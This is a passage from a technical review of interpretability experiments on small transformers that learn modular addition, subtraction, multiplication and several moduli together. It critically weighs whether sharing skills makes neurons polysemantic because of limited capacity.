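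The output weights were also asymmetric, with cosine and sine waves of unequal strength. Learning two skills may not be the cause, since Furuta and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in transformers that learned only subtraction, modulo 97. The LessWrong researcher listed training on subtraction alone as the first follow-up experiment.

The evidence for superposition is a plot of one neuron's activity for every a and b, in which the researcher saw what might be several patterns laid over one another along the a-axis. The plots for addition and subtraction looked similar, which is some evidence against separate pathways. Nobody calculated how much of each neuron's activity a single frequency explains, so we can't tell whether this network had more neurons that mix frequencies than one that only adds.

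There was probably no shortage of neurons. The researcher changed no other settings, which implies a layer of 512, and Swaroop's simpler networks needed only 192 to add modulo 97, so even two separate groups of that size would fit. If many neurons mixed frequencies, that would be evidence against a shortage as the cause, but lower density could still have contributed. By the earlier kurtosis formula, a wave that is active for only one of two equally common operations has a kurtosis of 1.5/0.5 = 3, the threshold above which sharing neurons becomes beneficial. The researcher didn't vary the width or the balance between the operations, so the experiment can't test either explanation.

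### Can an addition circuit subtract?

Furuta and colleagues tested more directly whether the two operations use the same circuit. They took a transformer that had grokked one operation, froze everything except the embedding and the output weights, and trained those two parts on another operation. A transformer that had grokked addition could not learn subtraction this way, even with 90% of the questions in the training set. Embeddings transferred well between the two operations, but Furuta and colleagues concluded that the algorithms differ significantly.

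The test is less conclusive than it seems. Addition gives the same answer when a and b are swapped, so a circuit trained on it may treat its two inputs alike. Both numbers use the same embedding table, so retraining it can't flip the sign of b without also flipping the sign of a. If the circuit does treat its inputs alike, the retrained parts couldn't distinguish a − b from b − a, even if subtraction only required flipping the sign of b. A frozen subtraction transformer also failed to relearn subtraction, and a difference in algorithm can't explain that failure.

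When Furuta and colleagues trained a network on a mixture that included addition, subtraction and multiplication, they found the same pattern of waves in the scores for addition and subtraction. They took this to mean that both operations can use one representation, even though a network trained only on addition develops a quite different representation from one trained only on subtraction.

### Carrying and borrowing

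The other main experiment on addition and subtraction uses ordinary arithmetic, where the network writes out an answer digit by digit. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) trained 46 small transformers on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Sixteen learned only addition, seven only subtraction, and 23 both. Twenty-nine of the 46 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions.

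The models write their answers from left to right, which makes carrying difficult. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the leading 1 depends on the last pair of digits. From the trained models, Quirke and colleagues worked out a method that puts each pair of digits into one of three classes:

- If the digits add up to 10 or more, the pair produces a carry.
- If they add up to 8 or less, it produces none.
- If they add up to 9, the pair is undecided, because it produces a carry only if it receives one.

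An undecided pair takes its class from the pair to its right. In 555 + 448, the classes are undecided, undecided and carry, so all three pairs produce a carry. The model can then write the leading 1 before the other digits. Each later digit is the last digit of a pair's sum, plus 1 if a carry comes in.

Subtraction follows the same plan with borrowing, and a pair is undecided when its digits are equal. Negative answers need an extra step because the model has to subtract the first number's digits from the second's, as in 325 − 329 = −004. A model with both skills therefore handles three kinds of question: addition, subtraction with a positive answer and subtraction with a negative answer.

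Nine of the 23 mixed models learned both operations from scratch. For the other 14, Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of a trained addition model into part of a usually larger network. They then trained the whole network on 80% subtraction and 20% addition.

Quirke and colleagues disabled parts of a model one at a time and recorded which questions it then got wrong, to find out what each part did. Each part, which they called a "node", was one attention head or one whole neuron layer at one position in the text. The table shows how many nodes each kind of question needed in a mixed model that started from an addition model.

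| Kind of question | All 96 nodes in use | The 48 copied nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 (64%) | 42 (88%) |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 70 (73%) | 40 (83%) |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 53 (55%) | 29 (60%) |

At least 34 of the 48 copied nodes must have served both addition and positive-answer subtraction, since 42 served one, 40 served the other, and 42 + 40 − 48 = 34. The other 48 nodes were less widely shared. Taking the copied nodes out of the totals leaves 19 that served addition and 30 that served positive-answer subtraction, so as few as one may have served both. Starting from an addition model may therefore have increased the sharing. Quirke and colleagues also found shared nodes in mixed models trained from scratch, but the figures in the table come from a single model.

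Disabling nodes one by one also misses some that the model uses. If several nodes supply the same information, the model can lose any one of them without making mistakes. Quirke and colleagues discovered this when they kept only the nodes they had identified in a six-digit mixed model and replaced the others' outputs with averages. Addition retained 89% of its accuracy, but subtraction retained only about 50% for positive answers and 37% for negative ones. Restoring about ten attention heads that delivered borrow information raised both subtraction figures to at least 94%. Because the method had missed those heads' role in subtraction, the table probably understates how many nodes subtraction used.

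A lack of capacity doesn't seem to have forced the sharing. One six-digit mixed model had two layers and three heads per layer, the same size as the addition-only models. It started from an addition model and, on a million questions of each type, made no errors in addition and five in subtraction.

Sharing a network also did not always save nodes. At six digits, separate addition and subtraction models used 46 and 58 nodes, or 104 together, while a mixed model trained from scratch used 80. At eight digits, the separate models used 57 and 91, or 148 together, while the mixed model used 168. These mixed models had an extra layer and an extra head per layer, which may have spread the computation over more nodes. The nodes counted are heads and layers, so the counts can't show whether individual neurons were in short supply.

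### Shared features and polysemantic components

Quirke and colleagues call a node polysemantic if it serves more than one kind of question. This is a much looser meaning than the word has for neurons. A head or a neuron layer has many dimensions, so it can hold several features even if none of its neurons mixes them. A component that serves two operations may also carry a single feature that both need.

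Suppose an attention head brings the digits 7 and 4 to the position where the model writes the matching digit of the answer. Ignoring carries and borrows, the correct digit is 1 for 7 + 4, 3 for 7 − 4, and 7 for 4 − 7, since −3 is 7 modulo 10. If the head only delivers the two digits and a later neuron layer does the arithmetic, the head carries the same information for every question, which is reuse. If its output already contains the 1, the 3 and the 7 as separate signals, it carries several features, which is polysemanticity. Disabling the head would ruin all three answers in either case, so this kind of test can't distinguish the two.

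Another experiment by Quirke and colleagues suggests that many attention heads only passed digits along. They tried to preserve the copied addition circuits by restoring the circuits' original weights every 100 training steps. The mixed model made eight subtraction errors in a million when they restored only the attention heads, and 3,120 when they also restored the neuron layers.

Heads tuned for addition could apparently be used for subtraction with little change, while the neuron layers had to adapt. The evidence is weak because there was only one model of each kind, and the two had different numbers of heads. Both models also had extra layers where subtraction could develop separately. Quirke and colleagues concluded that both kinds of restoration constrained learning too much.

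Better evidence comes from the directions along which the network stores information. If two operations share a feature, its direction should be the same for both. Quirke and colleagues compared these directions in one mixed model using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 or −1 for directions along the same line and 0 for directions at right angles. The directions for an incoming borrow in positive-answer and negative-answer subtraction had a cosine of about 0.9 in absolute value. The cosine between the directions for the carry in addition and the borrow in subtraction was only about 0.21.

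The two kinds of subtraction shared a borrow feature, but the carry was mostly a separate feature. The carry and borrow directions were nearly at right angles, although the network could have used a single direction with opposite signs, since a carry adds 1 to a digit and a borrow takes 1 away. The same neuron layers at the end of the model turned both features into answer digits, but it is still unknown whether the same neurons in those layers responded to both features or separate groups responded to each.

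Sharing can extend to larger models and more operations. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent each number as a point on a helix, a curve that winds around like a spring. The models use this representation for addition and subtraction, and it is also involved in multiplication and integer division. A component that carries a number's position on the helix would be useful for all of these tasks, but calling it polysemantic for that reason alone would be misleading.

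The choice of operation may be harder to trace to a single readable neuron. In a six-digit mixed model, Quirke and colleagues took the internal state just before the final neuron layer from an addition question and inserted it while the model was answering a subtraction question. The model then gave the correct addition digit 96% of the time. Changing the state along a single direction never had this effect. The signal for choosing between addition and subtraction apparently spanned many dimensions, even though each carry or borrow needed only one.

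Individual neurons in the network that worked modulo 79 would be straightforward to test. A researcher could record each neuron's activity on all 6,241 additions and all 6,241 subtractions, then fit a single frequency to each set. A neuron that follows frequency 28 in both sets uses one feature for two operations. A neuron that is active for only one operator is a specialist. A neuron that follows frequency 28 for addition and frequency 8 for subtraction would be polysemantic in the ordinary sense, even if a single frequency fit its activity well on each operation alone.

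## Addition, multiplication and other operations in one transformer

Multiplication requires more new machinery in an addition network than subtraction does. The network already has the waves and products that subtraction needs, but multiplication modulo a prime uses different waves. Transformers can still learn addition and multiplication together, along with several other operations. However, none of the three main experiments narrowed the network, so they show that these skills can coexist when there is spare capacity but don't test what happens when capacity is short.

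### Multiplication as addition in a different order

Every prime modulus has a number whose powers run through all the nonzero remainders. Modulo 7, one such number is 3. Its powers from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm, so the discrete logarithm of 6 is 3.

Multiplying two numbers modulo 7 amounts to adding their logarithms modulo 6. For 4 × 5, the logarithms are 4 and 5, which add up to 9, or 3 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 3 is 6, which is also the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. Zero has no logarithm, so a network has to learn products with zero separately.

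A network can therefore multiply by rotation, just as it adds, if it places the numbers around the circle in the order of their logarithms. But this changes the waves it needs:

| Number a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Wave for addition, cos(2πa/7) | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Wave for multiplication, cos(2π log(a)/6) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

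The multiplication wave looks jagged here. In the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, its values are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, which is a smooth cycle. Building it from ordinary waves takes all three frequencies available modulo 7:

0.29 sin(2πa/7) + 0.46 sin(4πa/7) + 0.75 sin(6πa/7).

The matching sine wave, sin(2π log(a)/6), is strong at the frequencies where the cosine is weak, and together the two are exactly equally strong at all three frequencies. The strength is spread equally over the frequencies for every prime, so the few key frequencies of an addition network are of little use for multiplication.

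This also explains why Furuta and colleagues reported that transformers trained on multiplication use all frequencies equally, which made the method look quite unlike addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a transformer of Nanda and colleagues' design to multiply modulo 113, without zero, and sorted the numbers by discrete logarithm before looking for waves. The embedding then had only four key frequencies, and 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their variation at a single frequency. With the numbers in ordinary order, no neuron did. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) had already given formulas using discrete logarithms for the weights of a multiplication network, and found similar periodic neurons in a trained network of 500 neurons. Nguyen found this method in about 80% of runs from different random starting points, so it may not be the only one.

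A network that only multiplies can thus have neurons as clean as those of a network that only adds, but a researcher who looked only for ordinary waves would call nearly all of the multiplying network's neurons polysemantic. To count the mixed neurons in a network with both skills, a researcher has to look for both kinds of wave.

Storing the frequencies for both addition and multiplication takes little room. The five addition frequencies of Nanda and colleagues occupy ten dimensions. Nguyen's four multiplication frequencies occupy seven, because the wave of frequency 56 alternates between 1 and −1 and has no separate sine. Together they would fill 17 of the 128 dimensions in that design. Neurons are more likely to run short, but the minimum number needed for both skills is unknown.

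### Several answers from every input

Yongzhong Xu studied the combination of addition and multiplication in most detail, in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*. The network was a two-layer transformer with 128 dimensions, 256 neurons per layer and about 303,000 parameters. Its input was two numbers modulo 97, with no operator. Two output layers used the same internal state, one to give the sum and the other to give the product. A version with 315,000 parameters had a third output layer for x² + y².

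The input has no operator, so the network has to add and multiply every time. The waves for addition are therefore as dense as in a network that only adds, and they lack the sparsity that made sharing neurons worthwhile in the toy networks. Clean neurons in this network would be weak evidence for spare capacity, since dense features could also explain them.

With the strongest weight decay, networks trained on one of these two operations solved most unseen questions after 2,500 to 3,100 steps, while networks trained on both took 9,700 to 16,100. Without weight decay, none of the networks trained on both generalised. Adding the second operation clearly made generalising harder, but insufficient capacity is only one possible reason. Two tasks that train the same weights can also interfere with each other even when many other weights are free.

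Multiplication usually came first. In the three-task networks, it was first or tied for first in 14 of 15 runs. Xu reports the full order as multiplication, then x² + y², then addition. That order appeared in all three runs with the strongest weight decay but in only three of the other twelve. With two tasks, the average gap was no more than a few hundred steps at most settings, and addition was ahead on average at the weakest weight decay.

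Xu suggests that multiplication comes first because it is nonlinear. This is doubtful, since multiplication modulo 97 is addition modulo 96 with the numbers relabelled, apart from the products with zero. Joint training may not be the cause either, because in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), transformers trained only on multiplication took 0.69 times as long to generalise as those trained only on addition.

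### Do the tasks use separate parts of the network?

The output layers for different tasks are nearly at right angles, with cosines below 0.08 in size, and Xu concludes from this that the tasks read from separate directions. But each output layer has 97 × 128 = 12,416 weights, and two random lists of that length typically have a cosine of about 0.01. The cosines were near zero throughout training, so they don't reflect anything the network learned.

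The cosines would also be small if both tasks read from the same direction, because the two layers' weights along it would follow nearly uncorrelated patterns. The addition layer's weights would follow an ordinary wave over the 97 answers, while the multiplication layer's weights would follow a wave over the answers' logarithms.

Xu has better evidence in a companion paper, *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026). For each task, Xu removed from the trained network the ten weight directions to which the task's loss was most sensitive. Removing the directions for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points but left accuracy on the other two tasks within 1% of its original level. The tasks evidently depend on different combinations of weights. Two tasks could still use the same neuron but depend on different weights, because each neuron in the smaller networks has 128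 incoming and 128 outgoing weights.

Xu also measured the cosine between the gradients of the two tasks. A training step that helps one task tends to help the other if the cosine is positive and hurt it if the cosine is negative.

| Weight decay | Cosine between batches of one task | Cosine between the two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.77 to 0.84 | 0.24 to 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 to 0.76 | −0.17 to 0.18 |
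| 0.1 | 0.14 to 0.49 | low |

Xu interprets the middle row as competition for capacity around the time of grokking. The negative values suggest some conflict, but tasks can conflict over particular weights in a network of any size. If a shortage of capacity is the cause, the cosines should be more negative in a narrower network, which Xu didn't test.

### Fragile weights and a different kind of superposition

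The trained two-task network was hard to compress. Xu took the change in each weight matrix since the start of training and kept only its 64 strongest independent directions out of 128. Accuracy fell to about 1%, the level of guessing. Keeping only the largest half of the individual changes, or making all the changes 5% larger or smaller, had the same effect. Xu concludes that the two skills use the full capacity of every matrix.

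A simpler explanation is weight decay. With these settings, AdamW shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each step, so almost nothing remains of the random starting values after 13,000 steps. The total change in a matrix therefore includes both the removal of those values and what the network learned. The starting values fill all 128 dimensions, so a compressed version of the change removes only some of them, and the rest go back into the network as noise. Compressing the final weights instead would avoid this. Running the same test on a network with one skill would also help, because that network might be just as fragile.

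In another test, Xu rebuilt the trained networks from the main directions in which all their weights had moved during training. On average, four to eight directions were enough for 90% accuracy on every task, and networks trained on three tasks needed slightly fewer than those trained on two. This result is the main basis for the claim that the algorithms are in superposition. But the count describes how the weights moved during training, not how many features the network has. If the weights had moved in a straight line, one direction would be enough, however many skills the network had learned.

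Xu also uses "superposition" in an unusual sense, to mean overlap among the weights rather than in a layer's activity. Later in the same paper, Xu writes that the tasks coexist through separation "rather than superposition". Neither statement is about individual neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that learning two or three skills made any neuron polysemantic.

Xu argues from a deletion experiment that a third task used up the network's spare capacity. At every training step, Xu removed part of the gradient that lay outside the main directions of movement, then recorded when the networks generalised.

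| Share removed | Two tasks, average step | Three tasks, average step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,050 | 22,400 |
| 1% | 18,100 | 28,400 |
| 5% | 36,900 | 32,000 |
| 7% | 42,500 | 50,100 |
| 10%, 15% or 25% | not within 50,000 | not within 60,000 |
| 50% | 36,850 | not tried |

The two-task network recovered when Xu removed half of this part of the gradient. Xu says that the three-task network did not recover, and infers that two tasks leave spare routes to a solution that a third task closes off. But Xu removed at most 25% in the three-task runs, and the two-task network also failed at 25%. Without a three-task run at 50%, these results don't show that the two networks differ.

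The time limit may also partly explain the failures at 10%. At 7%, the two-task network needed about 42,500 of its 50,000 steps, and the three-task network needed 56,000 of its 60,000 to learn addition. Small differences between the table's columns mean little, because each entry comes from a single random starting point, and a network with the same starting point and no deletion took 30,500 steps to learn addition in one experiment and 25,600 in another.

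Some of the overlap between tasks may be useful, with one task reusing part of another's circuit. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), Xu nudged the attention weights along the directions in which training was changing them most and recorded which inputs this affected. In a network trained only to add, the strongest wave in the resulting pattern was an ordinary wave of frequency 25 or 26, and it made up at most 40% of the pattern. In a network trained only to multiply, the strongest was a logarithm wave of frequency 29. No wave stood out in a network trained only to compute x² + y², but when a network learned all three tasks, the share of the x² + y² pattern at frequency 26 rose from 9% to 20%. Since x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy, part of an addition circuit could help with this task. The evidence comes from one starting point, and most of the pattern remains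 unexplained.

Capacity was probably never scarce in these experiments. The networks reached 98% accuracy on every task at every nonzero weight decay, and Xu describes the two-task networks as having far more parameters than they needed. In the companion paper, Xu changed only the network's size. With 2.2 million parameters and the strongest weight decay, the larger network learned all three tasks by step 6,400, while the original took about 25,000 steps. The extra width may have reduced conflict between the tasks, but a larger network might also learn a single task faster.

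### Mixtures that help and mixtures that hinder

Two years earlier, Furuta and colleagues had trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on mixtures of operations modulo 97. This network did receive an operator. The training set included 30% of each operation's possible questions unless the researchers raised the share.

| Mixture | Hard operation alone, with 30% of its questions | Result of mixing |
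|---|---|---|
| a + b, a − b, ab | each one generalised | failed with 30%, worked with more |
| a + b, ab + b | ab + b reached 6% | helped |
| a² + b², (a + b)², a² + ab + b² | a² + ab + b² reached 34% | helped |
| (a + b)³, a³ + ab | a³ + ab reached 5% | improved, then stalled |
| (a + b)³, a³ + ab² + b | a³ + ab² + b reached 4% | improved, then stalled |

The three basic operations hindered one another, although each is easy to learn on its own. Multiplication improved most slowly, the reverse of what Xu found in most runs, and Furuta and colleagues suggest that conflicting waves were the cause. More training examples fixed the problem without any added neurons, so the layer evidently had enough room for all three operations.

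In the mixture of squares, the hard operation is the average of the two easier ones:

a² + ab + b² = ((a² + b²) + (a + b)²)/2.

A network that has learned the easier operations may already have most of what it needs to learn the harder ones. This could explain why some mixtures of operations helped, but Furuta and colleagues did not trace how the network computed its answers. The results still show that adding a task does not always make learning harder.

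Furuta and colleagues found that the embedding of the network that learned all three basic operations had a few strong frequencies, as in addition, and cosine waves at every frequency, as in multiplication. Given Nguyen's result, the embedding probably contained a few ordinary waves and a few logarithm waves, and the logarithm waves looked spread across every frequency because the analysis put the numbers in their ordinary order.

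Logarithm waves could also explain the preference for cosines. A logarithm wave of even frequency has the same value for a and −a, so it consists entirely of ordinary cosines, while one of odd frequency consists entirely of ordinary sines, like the example modulo 7. The embedding would favour cosines if the network used mostly even logarithm frequencies, and three of Nguyen's four key frequencies were even.

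Logarithms also help explain why the frozen addition transformer could learn multiplication with a new embedding and new output weights, although it could not learn subtraction that way. A circuit that adds positions on a circle works for any positions. If the new embedding places numbers according to their logarithms, the same circuit can multiply, and the new output weights can translate the result back into a number.

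A network that receives an operator could therefore use the same neurons for addition and multiplication. Xu's network couldn't, because it needs the sum and the product at the same time. Each shared neuron would follow an ordinary wave on addition questions and a logarithm wave on multiplication questions, so it would be polysemantic even if hundreds of other neurons were idle. Furuta and colleagues analysed whole weight matrices, which can't show whether their network contained such neurons.

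The features also differ in density from those in Xu's experiment. Because the input includes an operator, a wave that only multiplication uses can be absent from the neurons on other questions. Mixed neurons in such a network could therefore come from reuse or lower density as well as from a shortage of capacity, and the width stayed at 512.

### Four tasks with different shapes

In *Four algorithms in one tiny brain*, Yudin (2026) combined less similar tasks. A transformer with 4.8 million parameters learned to divide and add modulo 149, find the larger of two numbers, and determine whether their sum is even or odd. All four tasks shared one output layer. The network has two layers and 384 dimensions, a design Yudin had described in *Inside the grokked manifold of mod-97 division*. It reached at least 98% accuracy on all four tasks from each of five random starting points.

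To see how the network represented its answers, Yudin averaged its final internal state over all questions with the same answer and plotted the averages.

| Task | Typical step at which it generalised | Arrangement of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Larger number | 250 | a curve ordered by size |
| Even or odd sum | 2,800 | two points on a line |
| Division | 4,200 | a ring in order of logarithm |
| Addition | 5,300 | a ring in ordinary order |

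Division subtracts logarithms where multiplication adds them, so its points form a ring when sorted by logarithm but look random in the ordinary order. The reverse is true for addition. The addition ring is already present in the embedding of the second number, while the division ring first appears after the first attention layer.

The network uses these arrangements. When Yudin shifted its final state by the difference between two answers' average states, the output changed to the intended answer 97% to 100% of the time on every task. A random shift of the same size produced the intended answer no more often than chance.

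In the earlier note, Yudin describes the four arrangements as perpendicular, but the full account includes an exception. Addition and the even-or-odd task share a direction, along which the network represents a wave of frequency 74. This is the highest frequency modulo 149, and its sine changes sign with every step from 1 to 148, so it separates odd numbers from even ones.

Whether the two tasks share a feature depends on whether the feature is described as a property of the input or of the answer. For 100 + 60, the sum is 160, which is even, but the answer modulo 149 is 11, which is odd. If the even-or-odd task refers to the ordinary sum, as Yudin's definition implies, the two tasks disagree in this way on almost half of all pairs. The shared direction would then represent two nearly unrelated features of the input but only one feature of the answer, because in both tasks it separates odd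 answers from even ones.

Yudin thinks addition was the last to generalise because of this direction. On this account, the network can't use the direction for addition while it is still guessing on the even-or-odd task. The two tasks' generalisation times were correlated across the five runs, which fits the explanation but could have other causes. Addition also doesn't require any particular frequency, since other networks add with only a few, chosen largely by chance. Training the same network without the even-or-odd task would be a good test of the explanation.

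If Yudin is right, two tasks interfered even though the network had plenty of free dimensions. Even if the model used every ordinary wave and every logarithm wave modulo 149, and each had its own dimension, they would fill only 295 of the 384 dimensions. Yudin also didn't reduce the width, so this is another case of tasks coexisting in a network with spare capacity. The analysis covers directions, so it doesn't show whether individual neurons served several tasks.

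Weight decay may have limited the network more than its width did. According to Yudin's overview of the series, *manifold features*, addition generalised 4.3 times sooner with a weight decay of 0.3 than with the usual 1.0. In Xu's networks, however, weaker decay made every task slower. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it could make tasks compete even when many neurons are idle, but nobody has shown that this happened in Yudin's model.

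### When the size of the network changes

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) trained networks of different sizes on addition and multiplication, then searched for the weights each operation needed. The two sets were partly separate but had many weights in common. The shared proportion kept changing with network size, even among networks already large enough to solve the task. A change in sharing is therefore not by itself a sign that a network lacks capacity.

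In *Small Models, Smarter Learning*, Hoover and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest model that could learn each task, which the three main experiments did not do. Their tasks included nested arithmetic expressions. When they combined modular addition or another hard operation with easy ones, such as taking the maximum, the models could learn with a half to a seventh of the parameters otherwise needed. Combining addition with a similar operation that alternated plus and minus signs did not reduce the number of parameters needed.

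The successful joint models in Both et al. represented numbers by their order, whether they were odd or even, and their position in the modular cycle. Models trained on one task lacked this structure. This difference is a reason to doubt that each new skill uses up some of a network's spare capacity. Yudin's model combined addition with taking the maximum, so it may have needed fewer parameters than a model trained on addition alone.

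## Addition under several moduli in one network

A second operation can introduce new features, a new way of combining them, or both, so it is hard to tell which one changed the neurons. A second modulus is a simpler change. The network still adds by rotation, but 50 + 60 is 13 modulo 97 and 110 modulo 113, and computing the two answers requires different waves. An experimenter can also control how many waves the skills share by choosing the moduli.

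Nobody seems to have published a test of spare capacity that trains one network on addition under several moduli. Xu varied the operation and kept the modulus at 97. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on moduli 53, 113 and 401, but each network learned only one modulus. Other researchers have trained single networks on many moduli, but none of them both varied the network's width and measured how many features each neuron carried.

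### When two moduli share a wave

A wave of frequency k modulo p advances by k/p of a turn each time the number goes up by one, and a wave of frequency j modulo q advances by j/q of a turn. The two waves are the same only if k/p = j/q, which means kq = jp.

Two different primes p and q have no nonzero frequencies in common. If a frequency k/p, with k a positive integer smaller than p, were equal to a frequency j/q, then kq would equal jp, so p would divide kq. Since p doesn't divide q, it would have to divide k, which is impossible because k is smaller than p. The 48 frequencies available modulo 97 and the 56 available modulo 113 are therefore 104 different frequencies.

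Moduli with a common factor do share waves. For 12 and 18, the condition becomes 3k = 2j, and the solutions are k = 2, 4 and 6 with j = 3, 6 and 9. These waves advance by 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 of a turn. The two moduli have six and nine frequencies, but only 12 different ones between them. In general, two moduli share the waves of their greatest common divisor, so 8 and 9 share none even though neither is prime. If one modulus divides another, the larger one has all the waves of the smaller, so a network that adds modulo 96 needs no new waves to add modulo 48, 32 or 24.

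Prime moduli thus add a new set of features with every skill, while moduli that divide one another add skills without adding features.

A wave can also depend on the remainders for two moduli jointly. Adding modulo 3 and modulo 5 at the same time is equivalent to adding modulo 15, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* describes a network of 1,024 neurons that learned to do this. Its single-frequency neurons were spread almost evenly over the seven frequencies, with about 146 for each. One of those frequencies is a wave modulo 3, two are waves modulo 5, and the other four depend on both remainders. Someone who regarded the two remainders as separate skills would call more than half the neurons polysemantic, even though the layer had plenty of spare capacity. But this network needed the joint waves only because it had to give both remainders as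 a single answer, rather than through a separate output for each.

### When a layer would run out

If each modulus needs F frequencies of its own, and each frequency needs n neurons of its own, a layer of 512 neurons has room for 512/(F × n) moduli, rounded down.

| Frequencies per modulus (F) | Neurons per frequency (n) | Neurons per modulus | Moduli that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 25 |
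| 5 | 8 | 40 | 12 |
| 7 | 8 | 56 | 9 |
| 48 | 4 | 192 | 2 |

The values of F come from measurements on networks with one modulus. The transformer that adds modulo 113 used five frequencies. Nguyen found four to seven in transformers that multiply modulo a prime, for ten primes from 59 to 113, so F does not seem to change much with the modulus in that range. The 48 in the last row is for networks with one hidden layer, which use nearly every frequency modulo 97.

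The values of n are less certain. The theorem of Li and colleagues implies eight neurons per frequency, but it applies to neurons that square their input. The value of four comes from dividing the 192 neurons that Swaroop's ReLU networks needed modulo 97 by 48 frequencies. A transformer with only a few frequencies might need more neurons for each one. It is purely an assumption that F and n stay the same when a network learns several moduli.

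The network might run out of embedding dimensions before it runs out of neurons. The five frequencies for each modulus take up ten dimensions, so a 128-dimensional embedding can hold 12 moduli without overlap. The layer also has room for 12 moduli at eight neurons per frequency. If a network of this size began to mix features at the thirteenth modulus, it would be unclear whether it was short of neurons or dimensions.

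### How a network could avoid new waves

The estimate also assumes that prime moduli really do force a network to use separate waves. There are at least two ways round this.

Waves for different moduli can be almost identical over the range of sums the network handles. At each step, frequency 6 modulo 97 advances by 6/97 of a turn and frequency 7 modulo 113 by 7/113, a difference of 1/10,961 of a turn. Even at 224, the largest sum of two numbers below 113, the waves are only about 2% of a turn apart. A network could use one wave for both moduli and lose less than 1% of the correct answer's score at that frequency. Doubling both frequencies gives another close pair, 12 and 14, with twice the difference.

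Second, the network could add the numbers without wrapping and apply the modulus only in the output weights. If the inputs run from 0 to 112, their ordinary sum has 225 possible values. Waves with 112 different frequencies, plus a constant, are enough to build any function of that sum, including its remainder for every modulus. If each modulus has its own output weights, the network therefore never needs more than 112 frequencies, however many moduli it learns. At four neurons per frequency, it would need at most 448 neurons, so a layer of 512 would always be large enough.

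Llama-3.1-8B, a large language model, uses a version of the second method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how it answers questions about weekdays, months and hours, which wrap around at 7, 12 and 24. Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal representation of the sum from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually answered with the unwrapped sum, or sometimes with that number plus 100.

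In the layer that does the adding, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do most of the computation for all three cycles and for ordinary addition. Each neuron's activation follows a wave that repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. None is dedicated to a cycle of 7, 12 or 24. Disabling the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%.

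This is the closest thing to a neuron-level result on several moduli, and the neurons look readable even though the model has much else to represent. However, Feucht and colleagues recorded them only on questions about arithmetic and calendars. The same neurons may respond to unrelated features in other text, as we would expect if the language model were short of capacity.

The frequencies that networks use for ordinary addition also appear to be flexible. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes transformers trained on three-digit addition, with one input symbol for each whole number. The frequencies in their embeddings depended on the training algorithm and the random starting point, and with one algorithm they matched no modular period. A network trained on several moduli might therefore be able to learn frequencies that serve more than one of them.

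### Small transformers trained on many moduli

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained a four-layer transformer to continue sequences in which each number is *a* times the previous one plus *c*, modulo *m*. The training set used 128 moduli up to 2,457. The input did not include *a*, *c* or *m*, so the model had to infer them from the sequence. It could do this even for moduli not in its training set.

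The model shared features across moduli instead of keeping a separate set for each. Attention heads in its first layer specialised in small factors, grouping numbers by their remainder modulo 3, 4 or 14, for example. Many moduli have these factors in common, so the model could use one head for many of them. To check that the model relied on the heads, Tao and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time with a constant. For m = 2,352 = 2⁴ × 3 × 7², replacing the output of the head that grouped numbers modulo 14 destroyed the part of the answer that depends on 7. The parts that depend on 2 and 3 became less accurate but stayed above chance.

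The heads could also interfere with each other. Remainders modulo 3 are useless for the modulus 2,048, which is a power of 2, and removing the head that computed them improved some parts of the model's answers. Performance also rose with the number of heads, with the largest gain from one to two. Tao and colleagues suggest that extra heads let the model cover more prime factors. That would be a capacity effect, but in heads rather than neurons.

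They examined neurons in a different model, which had one layer and learned only the modulus m = 2,048. Each of its ReLU neurons responded periodically, with its own period, to the number the model was about to predict. They did not repeat this analysis for the model with 128 moduli, so the most important comparison for the spare-capacity argument is missing.

In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) gave the modulus as part of the input. Their model received a, b and c, with c between 1 and 100, and had to find the remainder when a to the power b is divided by c. It was a four-layer encoder-decoder, a transformer with one part that processes the input and another that generates the output.

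The network's accuracy rose in steps, and it rose at the same time for related moduli. Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750, accuracy for 23, 46, 69 and 92 went from about 20% to 100%. Multiples of 31, 39 and 47 showed similar jumps. Reuse of earlier learning would explain this well. The remainders modulo 2 and 23 determine the remainder modulo 46, and those modulo 4 and 23 determine the remainder modulo 92. The network had mastered 2 and 4 in the first 100 epochs, so it only had to learn 23. The same goes for 69 if the network had learned addition modulo 3 by then.

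But Africa and colleagues did not find the shared feature. When they plotted the main directions of the embedding, neither multiples of 23 nor even numbers nor primes formed a clear group after the jump. The timing comes from a single random starting point.

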